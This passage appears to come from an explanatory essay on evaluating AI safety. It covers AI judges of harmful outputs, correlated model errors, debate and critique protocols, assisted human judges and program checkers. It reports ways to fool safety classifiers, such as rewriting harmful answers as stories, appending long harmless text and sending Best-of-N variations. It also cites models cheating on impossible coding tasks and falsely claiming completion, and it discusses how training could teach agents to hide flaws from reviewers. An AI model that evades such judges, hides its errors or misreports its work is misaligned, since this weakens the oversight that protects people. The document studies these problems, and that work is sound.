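Disguising a request also makes the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32 per cent under one such attack and 49 per cent under another. An attacker who cannot check the answers would find them much less useful. The gap between the two attacks suggests better disguises are possible, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find them. Judging the whole exchange also helps only if the attacker makes the entire request within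 it.

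## Can AI judges or automatic checks do better?

Even with a narrow definition of failure, someone or something has to apply it to each output. Developers increasingly use language models for this, as Anthropic did when it graded attacks on its weapons filters. A model can label outputs far more cheaply than people can, so a developer could afford to label the 3 million or more samples needed for a target failure rate of one in a million, but the labels would still have to be right on the hard cases.

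### How often AI judges are wrong about harmful outputs

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available models trained to recognise harmful answers, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. Three people had voted on each label. The team then changed the answers without removing any harmful content. They had another language model rewrite the answers as stories and, in a separate test, added text to the originals, such as a long harmless answer.

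| AI judge | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Missed when rewritten as stories | Missed with the most effective added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% | 94% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

WildGuard missed only one of the 50 original harmful answers, but it missed all 50 when the team added a long harmless answer after each one. The HarmBench classifier missed 24 per cent in the same test, and 94 per cent when the added answer was much longer. A person who relabelled the stories agreed with every original label, so the change of style caused errors only in the AI judges. The sample was also too small to establish a low miss rate. By the rule of three, a judge that caught all 50 harmful answers could still miss 6 per cent of harmful answers in general.

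False alarms are common when someone is attacking the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models and used one AI judge to pick out the answers that looked harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these answers and found only 1,437 harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its description of the ratings fits these counts.) Four other AI judges then rated a selection in which half the answers were harmful. They scored less than 60 per cent on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

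These answers were harder than most, because another AI judge had already flagged every one. Nobody labelled the answers that this earlier judge had passed, so the study cannot show how many harmful answers that judge missed.

One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 variations of a request. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers would produce about ten false alarms. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack until the researchers corrected for false alarms, after which it was the weakest.

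Both studies used older models as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two answers. On 400 general pairs, they agreed with the reference answer 92 per cent of the time on average. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, they averaged 71 per cent, only slightly better than the 65 per cent for five much smaller open models. These results do not suggest that safety is easy for the newest models to judge. However, they do not give miss or false alarm rates, because choosing between two answers is a different task from deciding whether one answer is a failure.

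### Do different models make different mistakes?

A developer could combine several AI judges, but shared errors limit the benefit, as they do with people. The error correlation between the three newest models Hossain tested was 0.60 on the safety pairs, although the models come from different companies. A majority vote of the three was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less than their average accuracy of 71 per cent.

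*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct, so the judges in this study overrated models that were less accurate than themselves.

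Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so this error rate would probably be lower on easier material.

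Some of the measured correlation may come from errors in the reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the case right is marked wrong, so the judges appear to err together. Suppose 5 per cent of the reference answers are wrong and each judge independently errs on 3.2 per cent of pairs. The judges would then appear wrong on about 8 per cent of pairs, with an error correlation of about 0.57. Hossain and colleagues measured an error rate of 8 per cent and a correlation of 0.56 on the general pairs. They found that adding wrong reference answers barely changed the correlation among small open models, but those models were wrong on more than a third of pairs anyway.

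Wrong reference answers are less likely to explain the safety result, because about a quarter of them would have to be wrong or debatable. Adding five small models to a vote of six large ones raised accuracy on safety slightly, from 67 to 71 per cent.

### Redwood's circular problem

Redwood had a more basic problem when it tried to automate its attacks. A program could change words until the classifier accepted a passage, but someone had to check that the passage still described an injury. Ziegler told Filan that if the team had a model that could do this check, "you should have just used that as your classifier". Attackers would then have looked for that model's mistakes, and the team would have needed an even better judge to confirm them.

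The difficulty is smaller if the better judge is too slow or expensive to check every output in use, because a developer can still have it label the training data for a cheaper model. A judge may also have information that the filter lacks. For example, a judge that is given the injury described in the original passage only has to check whether the rewritten version still describes it.

Ziegler accepted that the paper had somewhat overstated its case against training a model to attack the classifier. Such a model could find passages that are especially useful to label. Redwood had tried something similar by asking people to label passages on which several classifiers disagreed, and this made better use of each label. But Ziegler still doubted that a model with the same starting knowledge as the classifier could reliably find its failures without more human data.

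Even an expensive AI judge has to be calibrated against more trustworthy labels, which usually come from people.

### Critique and debate

AI systems can also help people judge instead of replacing them. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an output, and a person checks whether they are real. For example, the model could point out that the father in Redwood's afterlife passage must be dead, which is easier to confirm than to notice.

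In debate, one AI system defends a claim and another attacks it. They break the dispute into smaller questions until they reach some that a person can answer directly. Both methods could correct systematic errors that judges make because they overlook a fact. Adding votes from unaided judges would only repeat those errors. The methods help less if a person understands the small question and still gets it wrong.

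*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes a form of debate that tolerates some of these wrong answers. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. The proposal assumes that people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of questions from a stated distribution, and that nobody knows which ones.

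One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may mark any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the distribution. Whenever the human judge gets a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with his own.

Bob can choose the most damaging set of wrong answers within the limit, and the judge's real errors are one of the sets he can choose from. If Alice's argument works against his choice, it will also work against the judge's real errors. UK AISI concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for her statement that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

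For example, suppose Alice claims that a program is safe. If her whole case depends on one question about one line of code, Bob will mark that question and answer it in his own favour. She needs separate arguments that rest on different questions, so that Bob cannot mark enough questions to defeat them all.

Bob cannot list in advance every question he would mark. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob once he has seen the statement, then asking that copy about each question as it comes up. The developer resets the copy every time and uses random questions from the distribution to check that it does not mark too many.

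### Where the errors might concentrate

The same post warns that the protection depends on which distribution of questions the developer has in mind. People may rarely err on the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer towards strange ones. If people err on one ordinary question in 10,000, and debates only reach the questions people get wrong, every answer could be wrong. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

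Claims about rare things are also hard to defend under this rule. A commenter on the post imagines a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, where ε applies to questions about all possible programs. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overwrite every answer that would help Alice. The commenter was unsure how far the analogy applies.

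Rare failures could raise the same problem. If ε is 1 per cent and questions about hidden poison make up 0.1 per cent of the distribution, Bob can overwrite them all. Alice would then have to argue from other questions to show that a story contains no hidden poison.

Another objection in the comments is that nobody can check ε by experiment, because many of the questions have no established answers. The reply is that larger teams with more time and expertise sometimes give more accurate answers, so if the developer knows the distribution, comparing ordinary judges with these teams gives some idea of ε. Otherwise, the developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little.

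Comparison with better teams, like other expert review, cannot reveal errors that the experts share. Raising ε until progress stops, an option the reply concedes "isn't amazing", measures how much error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but people might make more errors than that.

### Experiments with assisted judges

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler kinds of help on 192 people, who answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, discussed them with a version of GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. Participants knew that the model was usually right. Its own answers, collected beforehand, were correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round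 debate.

Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent. The model alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, they reached the right answer only 72 times, and in 20 of those the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. As judges of the model's answers, they therefore had a miss rate of about 62 per cent. Their overall accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 18 per cent, which is how often they failed to choose the right answer when the model had it right.

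Reading arguments for both sides made no significant difference to overall accuracy. It helped when the model was wrong, but the team had not planned that comparison in advance.

For a second study, the team paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The group with the list scored 73 per cent and the group without it 74 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

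In a more encouraging study from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the data and suggested that many participants had answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its users know.

In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods and settings they tested, and say the results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The models were also much weaker than current ones. A stronger model could give better help, but its mistakes might be harder to spot. Some of the participants who caught GPT-3.5 in an error did so by getting it to contradict itself, which would not work on a model whose mistakes were consistent.

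### Does training leave the mistakes that reviewers miss?

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), also from the AI Security Institute, argues that training can make errors harder to find in the work of AI agents that would research whether newer AI systems are safe. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are increasingly ones that reviewers overlook. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

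Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would catch 90, and training eliminates those 90. The agent then makes only ten mistakes, which is an improvement, but reviewers miss all ten, so its work looks better than it is.

More worryingly, training could increase the number of undetected mistakes if hiding a flaw earns the same approval as fixing it and is easier to learn. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that training could make errors harder and harder to spot, but they give no measurements of this. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models can produce misleading work, but the developers detected these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently fairly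 easy to catch.

There is some evidence elsewhere that optimisation can find a judge's weaknesses. The robot hand learned to fool its human judges by only appearing to hold a ball, and Best-of-N accumulates the false alarms of AI judges. But this does not always happen. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports that running attacks for longer did not consistently raise the judges' scores or make their verdicts less accurate.

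Researchers could test the claim more directly with an exercise proposed by Bowkis and colleagues. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. Running the exercise before and after training on reviewers' approval would show whether the second team misses more errors after the training.

### Checks that a program can make

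Some tasks need no human or AI judge because an ordinary program can recognise a failure. After the injury project, Redwood Research moved to simple tasks of this kind to get results much faster than contractors could provide. The team wanted to learn, for example, whether training on weak attacks protects a model against strong ones. With a reliable checker, testing 3 million outputs takes little more effort than generating them, and the training labels contain no random errors. However, these tasks are less realistic, and Redwood Research expected that many of the answers would not transfer perfectly to more powerful systems.

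A checker that follows fixed rules gives the same verdict on the same case every time, so its errors are systematic. Software tests, for example, run a program on selected inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can pass a faulty program if none of the inputs triggers the fault, or fail a correct one by requiring a detail that was missing from the task description.

Suppose a benchmark uses such tests to grade code written by AI models, and the tests for 30 per cent of its tasks are faulty. If all the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, a perfect model would score only 70 per cent. If some accepted wrong solutions, a model trained on those tests could get full marks for faulty code. Unlike a labeller's tendency to make mistakes when tired, a faulty test can be fixed permanently, but only once someone notices the fault.

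A formal proof about a program covers every input, including those too rare to turn up in a test. The developer writes a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms each step of a proof that the program meets it. If the checker is sound and the hardware behaves as assumed, the program never violates the specification.

The specification can still be wrong. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, but its author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list could then be validly proved to meet the specification, even though it is useless for sorting.

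People have to judge only one specification instead of millions of outputs, so they can spend months examining it and looking for absurd programs that satisfy it. This helps a lot when the requirement is easy to state mathematically, but nobody knows how to write a mathematical specification for a story in which no character is injured. A developer could prove that a filter blocks every sentence containing a word from a list of wounds and weapons, but the sentence about the father in the afterlife would still get through.
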